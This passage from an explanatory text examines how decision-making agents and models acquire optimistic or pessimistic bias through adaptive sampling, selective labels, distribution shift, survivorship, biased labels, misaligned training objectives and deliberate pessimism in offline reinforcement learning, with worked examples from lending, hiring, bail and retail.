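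Shin and colleagues distinguish three rules that such an agent follows. The sampling rule determines which option to try next, and they call it optimistic if a higher result from an option leads the agent to try that option more. The stopping rule determines when the trial ends, and it is optimistic if a higher result ends the trial sooner. The choosing rule determines which option to report on at the end, and it is optimistic if a higher result from an option makes the agent more likely to choose it.

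Their theorem gives the sign of the error when only one of the rules depends on the results. Optimistic sampling makes an option's sample mean too low on average, while optimistic stopping and optimistic choosing each make it too high, though in special cases the error is zero. "Optimistic" describes the rule, not the estimate.

For an option named in advance, the size of the error is

average error = −Cov(sample mean, number of trials) / average number of trials.

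The covariance is positive when the sample mean and the number of trials tend to be high together. The formula follows from writing the average total of all results in two ways. Whatever led the agent to make a trial, its result equals the option's true mean on average, so the total averages the true mean times the average number of trials. The total is also the sample mean times the number of trials, and the average of that product equals the product of their averages plus the covariance. When the covariance is positive, the sample mean must therefore be lower than the true mean on average. In Denrell's example, the number of observations is 12 or 3, which averages 7.5, and the covariance is 1.06, so −1.06/7.5 again gives −0.141.

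Stopping has the opposite effect. Suppose 10% of customers would buy if offered a promotion, and a shop's agent offers it to one customer after another until the first sale. If the first customer buys, the trial ends with a recorded success rate of 100%. If the first sale takes 20 customers, the recorded rate is 5%. Shorter trials have higher recorded rates, so the covariance between the rate and the trial length is negative and the average error is positive. The recorded rate averages 26%, according to a formula that Shin and colleagues give for this case.

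When all three rules depend on the results, the net error can be positive or negative. A lucky result makes the agent more likely to report that option, which pushes the reported mean up. It also leads the agent to try the option more, which dilutes the luck and pushes the mean down. Shin and colleagues simulated two standard sampling methods on three options, always stopping after 200 trials, and the sample means of all three options were too low. They then studied lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best option. It stops when one option has had a set multiple of the trials of all the others combined, and it reports that option. They proved that the mean it reports is always too high on average. It was an open question whether other algorithms of this type behave the same way.

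The message of earlier work by Nie and colleagues was that data collected in this way have a negative bias. Shin and colleagues call that misleading for practitioners, because it holds only when the option and the stopping time are fixed in advance. A practitioner who relied on it might think the winning option's figure was a safe underestimate.

The two errors can also appear in one experiment. Suppose a company alternates between an old web page and a new one and stops as soon as the new page is clearly ahead. In a simulation of this kind of test, the estimate for the option corresponding to the new page was too high and the estimate for the other was too low, even when the two were equally good. Both errors would lead the company to overstate the improvement.

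### Selective labels

When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call such data selectively labelled because it records outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision-maker accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as a frequently overlooked problem when developers train models to help people with predictions.

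If the lender wrongly refuses group A, no repayments from that group come in to correct the estimate. Retraining the agent every month doesn't help, since the new records contain nobody from the group. A calibration check won't reveal the mistake either, because the lender only has outcomes for people who got loans.

Some developers assume an outcome for the options that were not tried. According to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), one common approach to hiring software counts every applicant the firm did not interview as someone it would not have hired. The software then treats each past rejection as evidence for rejecting similar applicants.

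Selective labels can also make an agent too optimistic. Suppose 100 applicants look identical in the lender's database, but a loan officer meets them all and approves the 60 who seem convincing. Of these, 5% default. Of the other 40, 20% would have defaulted. An agent that learns from the records estimates that such applicants default 5% of the time. If it replaces the officer and lends to all 100, the default rate will be 11%, which is above the threshold, and the lender will lose 1 per loan instead of making 5.

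Li and colleagues give a similar example from hiring. An algorithm would select 50 theatre majors for interviews, but the firm's recruiters interviewed only 5 of them. If the recruiters picked those 5 for good reasons that aren't in the data, the algorithm will overrate theatre majors in general.

The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the earlier screeners had useful information that the model lacks. This can be tested when cases are assigned to screeners at random. If screeners have such information, strict screeners, who accept fewer people, should pick better candidates. At the large American company that Li and colleagues studied, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. Yet the firm was no more likely to hire applicants passed by strict recruiters than those passed by lenient ones, so private information probably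 mattered little there.

### The bail study

American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial based on what they predict the defendants would do if released. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done. Judges also see defendants in court, so they may know things that are missing from the files. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, wanted to compare an algorithm with judges despite both problems.

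The researchers used the differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose each of two judges has 100 cases, and the lenient one releases 90 defendants while the strict one releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and the algorithm removes the 10 it rates as riskiest. They can then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80, without having to guess what any jailed defendant would have done.

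The algorithm did considerably better than the judges. In one simulation, following its rankings would have reduced crime by up to about 25% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced jailing by up to about 42% with no more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal. Any information the judges had beyond the files therefore did not make up for their errors.

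The comparison between judges covers only people whom the lenient judges released. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no data on what those defendants do when released, so any claim that courts could safely release them rests on an assumption. Judges may also have aims besides preventing the crimes that the algorithm predicts.

### Exploration

Exploration means trying options that look inferior or have no recorded outcomes, to learn their true value. One common method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), rates each option by the high end of its plausible range of values. The less the agent knows about an option, the wider this range and the higher the option's rating.

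For the lender, the favourable end is the estimated default rate minus 1.96 standard errors. If 3 of the first 25 borrowers in group A default, the estimate is 12% with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. The favourable end is then about zero, so the lender keeps lending and learns that the true rate is 8%. It also keeps lending to group B for a while. If B's observed rate stays at 12%, the favourable end rises above 10% after about 1,000 loans, at a cost of about 2,000. A multiplier smaller than 1.96 would end the trial sooner but make the lender more likely to drop a good group.

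Li and colleagues tried this method on 88,666 applications to the company between 2016 and early 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters had rejected 95% of them on the résumé alone, and 90% of the interviews they granted led to no hire. The researchers trained a model on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire someone it interviewed.

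They then built two algorithms on this model and had each pick as many interviewees from the later applicants as the recruiters had. The standard one, which they call supervised learning, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring one added a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were rare in the data. Both updated their predictions after every 100 applicants.

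| | Recruiters | Standard algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees the firm hires | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |
| Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviewees | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because many of the applicants they picked never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' chances of being hired from similar applicants who did. This works only if the recruiters had no useful private knowledge, and the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters supports that assumption.

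The standard algorithm seems to have passed over people who were about as good as those it chose. Li and colleagues compared each algorithm's top quarter of the applicants who were interviewed. The firm hired 14% of those only the exploring algorithm picked and 10% of those only the standard one picked. Li and colleagues do not treat that difference as significant, but the exploring algorithm's picks should have done clearly worse if the standard algorithm had been right to leave them out.

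The study is weaker evidence that exploration helps an agent learn. Neither algorithm ran live, so each could learn only from the applicants it picked whom recruiters had also interviewed, and neither visibly learned anything over the 16 months. Exploration improved learning only in simulations. In one, the researchers steadily raised the quality of Black applicants until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm learned this much sooner than the standard one, which rarely picked Black applicants for interviews and so had little data on the change. When the researchers instead lowered a minority group's quality, the exploring algorithm sharply cut the number it picked from that group.

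### What exploration costs

Exploration usually gives the organisation worse results at first. The exploring algorithm's estimated hiring rate was 5 percentage points below the standard one's, and Li and colleagues think this may be because it tried weaker candidates early on. By the end of the period the two rates were practically the same. They also point out that exploring helps little when the organisation already has plenty of data and the applicants aren't changing, but helps more when data are thin or conditions shift.

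Denrell and March similarly concluded that organisations are more willing to try risky and new things when they adapt more slowly or remember their past results less reliably. These organisations are also more likely to stay with options that really are poor.

A lender can limit the cost of exploration by lending to applicants just above its risk threshold. A loan to someone with an estimated risk of 11% has an expected loss of only 1. It is also more useful than a loan to someone far above the threshold, because a small correction to the estimate would change the decision. Lending to a few refused applicants picked at random is more expensive, but it also lets the lender audit its refusals.

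Exploration can also harm the people the agent decides about. The thousand or so loans to group B would include about 120 defaults, and those borrowers would have been better off if the lender had refused them. In hiring, interviews are limited, so interviewing one applicant in order to learn takes a place from another with a higher predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm also used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which raises questions under American discrimination law. When Li and colleagues removed those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the share among the recruiters' choices, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly.

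In bail decisions, a court can hardly release defendants it believes to be dangerous just to find out whether they are, because someone who had no part in the experiment could become a victim of crime. Kleinberg and colleagues could learn from releases that lenient judges had already made, but this requires decision-makers who disagree. If one agent with one threshold replaced all the judges, there would be no more lenient decisions to learn from.

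## Bias inherited from the historical record and the training objective

The optimizer's curse and the hot stove effect come from an agent's own choices, but an agent can also be biased before it makes any. Its training data may come from an unusual period, leave out failures or contain people's mistaken opinions, and it may have been trained to optimize the wrong quantity.

### Training on an unusual period

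Suppose the lender trained its agent in a boom, when 4% of borrowers defaulted, and now 8% do. The agent's scores are out of date, and Bayes' theorem shows how to correct them. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment:

a borrower's odds of default = overall odds of default × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the borrower's characteristics are among defaulters than among people who repay. If it has not changed, the lender only needs to update the overall odds:

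corrected odds = old odds × (new overall odds / old overall odds).

The overall odds of default have risen from 4/96 to 8/92, a factor of 2.09. A score of 6% means odds of 6/94, or 0.064. Multiplying by 2.09 gives 0.133, a probability of 11.8%. The agent approves this borrower because 6% is below the 10% threshold, and the lender loses about 1.8 on average. Until someone corrects the scores, the agent should lower its threshold to about 5%.

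An agent trained during a slump is too cautious. If 8% of borrowers defaulted then and 4% do now, the odds of default must be multiplied by 0.48, which corrects a score of 12% to 6.1%. The agent refuses this borrower, although the lender could expect to earn about 3.9 on the loan. It should accept scores of up to 18.8%.

The correction assumes that defaulters and people who repay each look the same as before and that only their proportions have changed, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) makes explicit. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists several names for this situation, including label shift and prior probability shift.

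*Shift Happens* (2021) contrasts it with covariate shift, in which the mix of applicants changes but the risk of each type stays the same. Suppose salaried borrowers default 2% of the time and self-employed ones 10%. If the self-employed share rises from a quarter to three quarters, the overall default rate rises from 4% to 8%, but scores of 2% and 10% are still right. Applying the correction would raise the accurate 10% score to 18.8% and make the agent over-cautious.

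The lender also needs to know the new default rate before its new loans have had time to go bad. Some methods estimate it from the scores of new applicants, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers' scores are often overconfident and need calibrating first. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, an existing error in a score carries over to the corrected score with the same size in log odds, but it can grow or shrink as a probability. If the score of 6% should have been 5%, for example, the corrected score should be 9.9% instead of 11.8%. The error has grown from 1 point to nearly 2, so the lender refuses a borrower it should narrowly accept.

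### Mortgage models in boom and slump

Kiefer and Mayock (2020) measured the size of these errors in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*. They used records of American mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016. They counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or had a worse outcome, such as foreclosure. They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in every other year.

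Among loans for home purchases, 11.8% of those from 2007 defaulted but only 1.4% of those from 2015. The model trained on 2007 loans predicted too many defaults for every other year, by between 12% (for 2008) and 363% (for 2015). The 2015 model predicted over 84% too few for 2007, putting the default rate below 2%. The 2006 model predicted 37% too few for 2007, only one year later. When Kiefer and Mayock gave the models the actual later house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment, the 2006 model's shortfall was still 12%, so a perfect economic forecast would not have removed the bias.

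The base-rate correction would not have been enough here, because the borrowers had changed as well. Their average credit score was 32 points higher in 2015 than in 2007. The 2007 model accounted for such differences, but it predicted a 2015 default rate of about 6.6%, which reflects only half of the actual fall.

Borrowers can also change in ways that the data don't record. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied subprime mortgages made while lenders were selling more and more of them to investors. A lender that sells a loan has less reason than one that keeps it to find out whether, say, the borrower's job is secure, because investors can only check what is in the file. A model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 predicted that about 6% of 2004 loans would default, but 13.9% did.

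The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom the unrecorded information mattered most. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor would leave these borrowers' scores too low and push safer borrowers' scores too high.

Kiefer and Mayock doubt that loan sales are the whole explanation, since their models also failed on loans made after 2008, when such sales had almost stopped. They suggest that the link between a borrower's file and later economic shocks keeps changing. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made their standard regression models more stable but did little for a more flexible machine-learning method.

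### Records that omit failures

Suppose a chain opens 100 shops in a new format. Sixty earn 10 a year each, and the other forty lose 20 each and close. The format loses 2 per shop on average, but an agent that learns only from the shops still open will estimate a profit of 10 because of survivorship bias. Unlike with selective labels, the company did try the failed cases, but their records then dropped out of the data.

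In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues traced 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. The 725 funds that had disappeared by the end had performed about 4% a year worse than the survivors. Looking only at survivors overstated average annual performance by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years.

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several poor years rather than one. A surviving fund's older returns have therefore counted towards more decisions about whether to close it than its latest return has. Longer samples contain more of these older returns, and they omit the funds that closed as a result of any of those decisions.

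Survivorship can also distort comparisons between options. Aggressive growth funds disappeared at 4.5% a year, against 2.9% for long-term growth funds. Leaving out the failures therefore probably inflates the apparent performance of aggressive growth funds more, and an agent that learned from the survivors would favour the riskier funds too much.

The problem persists in more recent data. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the asset manager Dimensional, reports that the median actively managed American share fund underperformed by 0.84% a year between 1991 and 2020 if we count only surviving funds, and by 1.44% if we count every fund.

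### Labels from hopeful or gloomy people

When outcomes take years to appear, developers may train a model on people's judgements instead. Random disagreements between these people average out, but the model learns any bias they share.

Doctors tend to overestimate how long dying patients will live. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* covers 17 studies in which clinicians estimated survival time. The typical estimate was too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five. In one study of 468 estimates, the median prediction was 77 days, but median survival was 24 days.

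*Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* reports the opposite error, excessive pessimism, among intensive-care staff. When doctors and nurses put a patient's chance of survival at 60% or less, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. They still ranked patients fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78. A model trained on their estimates could rank patients equally well and underestimate survival just as much. We can't tell from these figures whether the staff were being defensive or had misjudged the odds.

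The wording of the question can also bias labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, showed online workers items such as photographs of school meals. Some workers judged whether a meal broke the school's rules. Others said whether it had features that the rules prohibit, such as high sugar content, and the researchers inferred violations from their answers. The second method labelled more items as violations, by 15–20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and online comments. Models trained on labels from the second method wrongly flagged more items, so an agent that used them to enforce the rules would be too strict.

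One remedy is to train models on outcomes. In *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings were too optimistic by a median of 13.5%, while a model trained on actual earnings was off by 1.0%. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) finds that analysts' forecasts for 2012–2019 were also too optimistic. The analysts' quarterly forecasts were more biased than the model's but also more precise. People's estimates can contain information that a model lacks, so it may be better to measure and subtract their bias than to discard the estimates.

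### Forecasting the average when the costs are unequal

An agent can learn from a complete and accurate record and still make biased decisions if it forecasts the wrong quantity. The standard example is a newsvendor who has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose each missed sale costs 3 and each unsold paper costs 1.

If the newsvendor has ordered q papers, one more will save 3 if demand turns out to be above q and cost 1 if it does not. The extra paper is worth ordering as long as

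3 × P(demand > q) > 1 × P(demand ≤ q).

The two sides are equal when the probability that demand is at most q reaches 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, so the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. In general, the right percentile is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs, which *From Contextual Data to Newsvendor Decisions* (2023) calls the critical quantile. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) explains that if demand depends on the weather or the day of the week, the newsvendor should use the percentile for those conditions.

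Engineers usually train forecasting models to minimise squared error, which treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike and leads the model to predict the mean. If demand is symmetric, the mean is the 50th percentile, so when shortages cost more per unit than surpluses, an agent that orders the mean is over-cautious and orders too little, even though its forecast is unbiased. For example, suppose daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and each unit short costs 3 while each unit left over costs 1. The best order is about 113, and ordering 100 instead raises the average daily cost from 25.4 to 31.9.

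Ordering the mean can be too bold when costs or demand patterns are different. If each surplus unit costs 3 and each unit short costs 1, the right order is the 25th percentile of demand. Even with the original costs, a product that sells 50 units in one week out of five and none in the others has a mean demand of 10, but the right order, the 75th percentile, is zero.

Engineers can avoid this by training the model on the newsvendor's costs directly. Zhang and Gao (2017), in *Assessing the Performance of Deep Learning Algorithms for Newsvendor Problem*, found that this worked better than squared error on artificial and real data.

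The right training objective doesn't help, however, if the sales records omit demand that the shop failed to meet. Suppose the shop with a mean demand of 100 always stocks 100. It sells out on half of all days, and its records show sales of 100 on those days. The 75th percentile of recorded sales is then 100, while the 75th percentile of actual demand is 113, so the agent keeps ordering 100. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026) notes that the problem is worse when the critical quantile is high, because stock-outs are most likely to hide the upper end of demand.

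### Rebalancing rare cases

If 4% of borrowers default, a model that labels everyone safe is right 96% of the time. To stop models from doing this, developers often duplicate the defaults, create artificial ones or discard repaid loans until each group makes up half of the training data.

This is a base-rate shift that the developers created themselves. The odds of default are 1 to 1 in the training data and 4 to 96 in reality, so every borrower's predicted odds are 24 times too high. A borrower with a true risk of 2% gets a score of 33%. With a 10% threshold, the agent lends only to people whose true risk is below about 0.5%. Dividing the predicted odds by 24 corrects the shift.

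van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested rebalancing on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, about a fifth of which were malignant. The formula implies that rebalancing should raise the log odds of cancer by about 1.44, and the measured overstatement was between 1.32 and 1.50. The AUC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. Without rebalancing, a 50% cut-off caught only about 30% of the cancers, but lowering the cut-off to 19% caught about as many as rebalancing did.

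Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, found similar results in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Three rebalancing methods left the AUC unchanged or slightly lower, and all three made the predicted risks less accurate.

Undoing the shift in the odds may not fully restore calibration. Discarding common cases loses information, and in the ovarian study this lowered the calibration slope of the standard regression model from 0.99 to 0.85, a sign of overfitting. Andersen and colleagues also cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully correct the scores.

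### Telling the causes apart

An organisation can separate most of these causes by comparing its agent's scores with actual outcomes. It should start with cases from the training period that the developers held out of training, because later changes cannot have caused errors in those cases.

| Likely cause | What the organisation finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Scores are wrong even for the training period, by the factor that the training proportions imply | Divide the odds by that factor |
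| Biased labels | Scores match the labels, but both differ from outcomes | Train on outcomes, or measure the bias and subtract it |
| Base-rate shift | Scores were right for the training period, but the odds are now wrong by a similar factor at every score | Multiply the odds by that factor |
| Changed relationships | Scores were right for the training period, but are now much further off for some groups than for others | Retrain on newer cases |
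| Different applicants | The default rate has changed, but scores still match outcomes | None needed |
| Missing failures | Some of the projects or shops it started have no recorded outcome | Recover the missing records |
| Wrong objective | Forecasts are right on average, but shortages are more or less frequent than the costs justify | Forecast the critical quantile |

If the default rate rises from 4% to 8%, borrowers with scores of 2%, 6% and 20% should default about 4%, 12% and 34% of the time. Comparing scores with outcomes won't reveal missing failures, because the same cases are missing from the test data. The organisation needs a list of everything it started, preferably one made at the time. A shop for which a missed sale costs 3 and an unsold item costs 1 should run out of stock on about a quarter of days. It can check this even if its records don't show unmet demand, because it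 only needs to know whether it sold out.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) shows why the training-period comparison matters. When the auditors tested credit models across time, recalibrating the scores removed 64–93% of the calibration error, which suggests that most of it came from a changed default rate or a mismatch in the scale of the scores. One type of model also had a calibration slope of about 0.64, but its slope was already about 0.58 in the reference test without a shift, so the fault lay in the model rather than in changing conditions. This recalibration can identify the cause of an error but can't correct the scores in time for lending decisions, because it uses the outcomes of the test loans, which a lender wouldn't yet know.

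## Deliberate pessimism, and when it goes too far

The biases described so far are unintended, but engineers sometimes add one on purpose. In the method called pessimism, they lower the estimated value of options that have little data.

1. An agent that picks the highest estimate tends to pick options whose estimates are too high, and the options with the least data have the largest errors.
2. If the agent learns only from old records, no new data will correct those errors.
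3. Some other option is good and has plenty of data behind it.
4. The agent should therefore mark down uncertain options before it chooses.

Premise 1 is the optimizer's curse when some options have less data than others. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that an option can have the highest average because it has rarely been tried. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and single results have a standard deviation of 1. If nine options have 100 recorded results each and the tenth has only one, the tenth will have the highest average about 44% of the time.

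Penalizing uncertain options can help or hurt, depending on what the options are truly worth. Suppose option A's past results average 10 with a standard error of 0.5, and option B's average 11 with a standard error of 2.5. An agent that subtracts c standard errors from each average scores A at 10 − 0.5c and B at 11 − 2.5c, so it chooses A whenever c is above 0.5. If A is truly worth 10, that choice loses 1 per decision when B is truly worth 11 and gains 2 when B is truly worth 8.

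On these figures alone, B has about a 65% chance of being the better option, so an agent needs a further reason to pick A. For example, it could have information about what similar options are worth, which shrinkage takes into account, or it could be risk-averse and give bad results extra weight. Shrinkage and risk aversion are both different from pessimism.

### Pessimism, shrinkage and risk aversion

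Shrinkage can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Suppose the true values of such options have a standard deviation of 2. If their average is 9, shrinkage gives A 9.9 and B 9.8, so A ranks slightly higher. If their average is 12, it gives A 10.1 and B 11.6, which is higher than B's estimate before shrinkage. Subtracting one standard error instead gives A 9.5 and B 8.5 in both cases.

If the prior is right, shrinkage does at least as well on average as pessimism. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that no rule then has a higher expected value than combining the data with the prior and picking the option with the highest resulting estimate. Pessimism can therefore be better only if the prior is doubtful or the organisation cares about something besides the average.

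Unlike risk aversion, which is a response to variable results, pessimism is a response to missing data. Suppose B has 25 results with a standard deviation of 12.5. After 600 more results with the same average and standard deviation, its standard error falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and the pessimistic agent picks B however many standard errors it subtracts. A risk-averse agent may still reject B, because its results vary as much as before.

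Some organisations also dislike not knowing the odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Like any other preference, it should affect the choice of action, not the estimates.

### How unseen actions acquire inflated values

Pessimism is most common in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a sequence of actions from a fixed log without trying anything itself. A hospital might use this approach because it has years of treatment records but can't let an untrained program experiment on patients.

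Q-learning works badly on a fixed log because its updates use the highest Q-value in the next situation, which may belong to an action that is not in the log. Suppose a shop's log contains discounts of up to 20%. A neural network trained on it will still produce a value for a 60% discount. If that value is so overestimated that it is the highest, the update uses it and adds the error to the values of earlier actions. Further training on the log can't correct the mistake, because the log contains no 60% discounts.

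Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error. They used three kinds of log to train programs offline to control a simulated hopping robot. Each offline program did much worse than the program that had produced its log. In one test, the program that chose the actions learned from the same records as the offline program, with the same algorithm, yet the offline program did worse in every trial. When the log came from an expert, the offline program soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.

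Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation errors are not necessarily upward on average. They lead to over-optimism because the program picks the action with the highest estimated value, and they persist because it can't try that action. So premises 1 and 2 are well supported for this kind of learning. To address the problem, Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the program to actions similar to those in the log.

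### The penalty in Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, lowered the values instead of restricting the actions. Their method trains the program to minimise

α × (average Q-value of actions the agent favours − average Q-value of actions in the log) + ½ × average squared error of the usual update.

A larger α makes the agent more pessimistic. If the program stores a separate value for each action, the minimum for a single update is

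new value = usual value − α × (agent's share / log's share − 1),

where the shares are how often the agent and the log choose that action. Suppose the log contains action X 90% of the time and action Y 10%, while the agent would choose each half the time. The penalty lowers Y's value by 4α and raises X's by 0.44α. The average value of the agent's own behaviour falls by about 1.8α.

Individual value estimates can therefore still be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove only that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the agent's behaviour as a whole is very likely no higher than its true value. The required α shrinks as data accumulate. Their proof covers values stored in tables and some simpler models, but not deep neural networks in general.

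In tests on three logs from the hopping robot, the method's predictions were 7 to 43 points below the results the agent achieved. With an earlier version of the penalty, which left out the term for logged actions, the predictions were 23 to 157 points too low. So a small change in the penalty can make an agent much more pessimistic than it needs to be.

Kumar and colleagues also trained agents on logs from five Atari games. Their method beat two methods without such a penalty on all five games when trained on 1% of the records, and on three games when trained on 10%. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the theory that pessimism is less useful when there are more data.

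### What pessimism guarantees

Jin and colleagues proved a limit on how much a pessimistic agent can lose. The limit holds when the penalty is a valid error bound, meaning that with high probability it is at least as large as the error in every estimate.

1. The chosen option's true value is at least its marked-down score, because the penalty covers any overestimate.
2. Its score is at least the best option's score, because the agent picks the highest.
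3. The best option's score is at most two penalties below its true value. The estimate may be one penalty too low, and the agent subtracts another.

The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best option. Over a sequence of decisions, it loses at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path the best policy would take. Thin data on bad options do not affect these bounds, so, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, the log needs to cover only one good policy well.

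The guarantee is weak when the best option has little data. In the example, a penalty of two standard errors is 1 for A and 5 for B. The agent can lose up to 2 if A is best, but up to 10 if B is best.

Jin and colleagues also showed that, for problems with a certain linear structure, no method has a much smaller worst-case loss than their pessimistic one. But optimistic and neutral methods can also do well by this measure. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021), Xiao, Wu and colleagues studied agents that use a fixed log to pick one option. The agents came close to the smallest possible worst-case loss whether they subtracted a suitable margin for uncertainty from each option's average, added one, or left the average unchanged. The researchers also proved that any method that does as well as possible in one environment does far worse than necessary in another.

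Pessimism does well if the log covers at least one good option thoroughly, while optimism does well if it covers the bad options thoroughly, because the agent then knows to avoid them. Xiao and colleagues compared the two for logs that cover a random set of options well and the others hardly at all. With ten options, three of them well covered, pessimism has the better guarantee at least 99% of the time. With two options, as in the example of A and B, this drops to 50%. These figures compare limits on the loss rather than actual losses, but they found similar patterns in simulations.

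In real logs, people mostly choose what they believe works rather than acting at random, which should help a pessimistic agent. But if they dropped a good option after a few bad results, as in the hot stove effect, the agent will repeat their mistake.

### When the log contains no good option

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when premise 3 fails. An agent chooses between two options for 100 rounds. The log contains only one of them, which pays out half the time. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent always chooses the logged option, however good the other one is.

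They compared it with a Bayesian agent, which maximises its average result over all the values the unknown option might have. It tries the unknown option briefly and then keeps whichever option seems better. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unknown option was bad and much better when it was good. Suppose the trial takes 10 rounds. If the unknown option pays out 30% of the time, the agent loses 2 payouts by trying it. If the option pays out 80% of the time, the agent gains about 30 payouts over the 100 rounds.

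On 33 standard logs, a full version of the Bayesian method roughly matched the leading pessimistic methods, and on the realistic tasks it did best when the logs were of low quality. However, removing the penalty brought back the inflated values. Ni and colleagues controlled them by having the agent simulate 64 to 512 steps ahead, so that the estimated value at the end counted for little. If each step multiplies later rewards by 0.99, that value keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Versions that simulated only a few steps failed. So an agent can do without pessimism, but it needs another protection against overestimates.

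### When new data will arrive

Many agents start from a log and then collect results of their own, so premise 2 stops being true once they are in use. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) shows that the right amount of pessimism then depends on how long the agent will run.

Suppose an agent needs 600 more trials of option B for a reasonably reliable comparison with A. If B is truly worth 9, the agent loses 1 on each trial, or 600 in total. If B is worth 11, the agent gains 1 on each trial and on every later decision. An agent that will make 100,000 decisions therefore risks about 600 to gain about 100,000. An agent that will make only one decision never gets to use what it learns.

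Sentenac and colleagues designed an algorithm that starts pessimistic and gradually moves to exploration. They proved that at any point it does nearly as well as the better of the two approaches. The result applies to simple repeated choices, not to long sequences of actions.

Moving from offline to live learning can cause further problems. Suppose the behaviour in the log earned 10 on average, but the penalty has reduced its estimated value to 4. The agent tries something new, gets 6 and wrongly treats it as an improvement. *Cal-QL* (2023) calibrates offline training to make later live learning more efficient. One simple form of calibration would be to keep the estimate from falling below the logged average of 10.

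### Taking the smaller of two estimates

Programs that learn as they act also use a milder form of pessimism. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced clipped double Q-learning, in which the program makes two estimates of an action's value and uses the smaller. By 2021 this was the default in most advanced methods of its type, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021).

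The smaller of two unbiased estimates of an action's value is too low on average, by 0.56 if their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. But the agent then picks the action whose smaller estimate is highest, which biases the chosen estimate upward. With two equally good actions, the chosen estimate is still 0.10 too low on average. With three, it is 0.13 too high, compared with 0.85 too high when the agent makes only one estimate per action.

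Taking the smaller of two estimates can leave an agent too cautious or too optimistic. Several researchers report underestimation in live learning. In the offline tests by Kumar and colleagues, however, the smaller estimate was too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. Taking the smaller one probably did little to remove the error because both estimates came from the same log and shared its gaps.

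Researchers have tried to make the method less pessimistic. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a weighted mix of the minimum and the average, and *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) mixes the minimum with the maximum. Subtler corrections are not always better, however. *ADDQ* (2025) proposes one that adapts to each situation, but the plain minimum clearly beat it in simulated robot tasks.

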